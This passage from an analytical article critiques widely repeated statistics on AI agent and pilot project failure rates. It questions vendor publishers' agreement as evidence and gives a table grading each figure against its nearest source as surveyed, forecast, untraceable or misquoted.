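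Repetition also makes weak figures look stronger than they are. Torres introduces his list by claiming that "multiple independent studies converge" on the same numbers. The list contains a test of financial impact, a count of proofs of concept and a forecast of cancellations. These measure different things, so they couldn't converge even if each were accurate. Several of the publishers also have products that a high failure rate helps them market. Lenovo sells equipment and services for getting AI into production, Beam AI sells a platform for agents, and OpenBooklet, which published Torres's article, runs a marketplace for agent skills. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with no stake in the answer.

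### Grades for the figures

In the table, "untraceable" means the claim comes without a study that a reader could look up, though one may exist. "Misquoted" describes the version in the first column, not the source.

| Claim as people repeat it | What the nearest source supports | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of AI pilots fail | NANDA: 5% of organizations reached production with a custom tool, and 20% ran a pilot | Surveyed, misquoted |
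| Bought AI tools succeed three times as often as in-house ones | NANDA: about 67% against 33%, or twice as often | Surveyed, misquoted |
| Companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | Gartner predicted this in June 2025 | Forecast |
| 40% of agent projects fail because of hidden costs | No named source, though it resembles Gartner's forecast | Untraceable |
| 88% of AI agents never reach production | IDC, 2024: about 12% of proofs of concept for all kinds of AI were in production | Surveyed, misquoted |
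| 42% of companies scrapped most of their AI initiatives in 2025 | S&P Global, according to Forte Group; counts companies and covers all AI | Surveyed |
| Scope creep and poor data cause 61% of agent project failures | Digital Applied's own analysis, with no list of cases | Untraceable |
| Tool misuse causes 31% of production failures | No named study | Untraceable |
| Schema drift and silent partial failure account for 63% of 4,000 traces | The Agent Brief: 63% of incidents, with the label "DeepMind" but no paper | Untraceable, misquoted |
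| 73% of deployments have reliability failures | No named study; the nearest match concerns prompt injection | Untraceable |
| Context drift or memory loss causes 65% of business AI failures | No named study | Untraceable |
| MAST's shares are the causes of production failures | Cemri and colleagues: shares of failure labels in benchmark runs | Measured, misquoted |
| Unconstrained tool selection is a main cause of production failures | No known study measures its share | Unmeasured |
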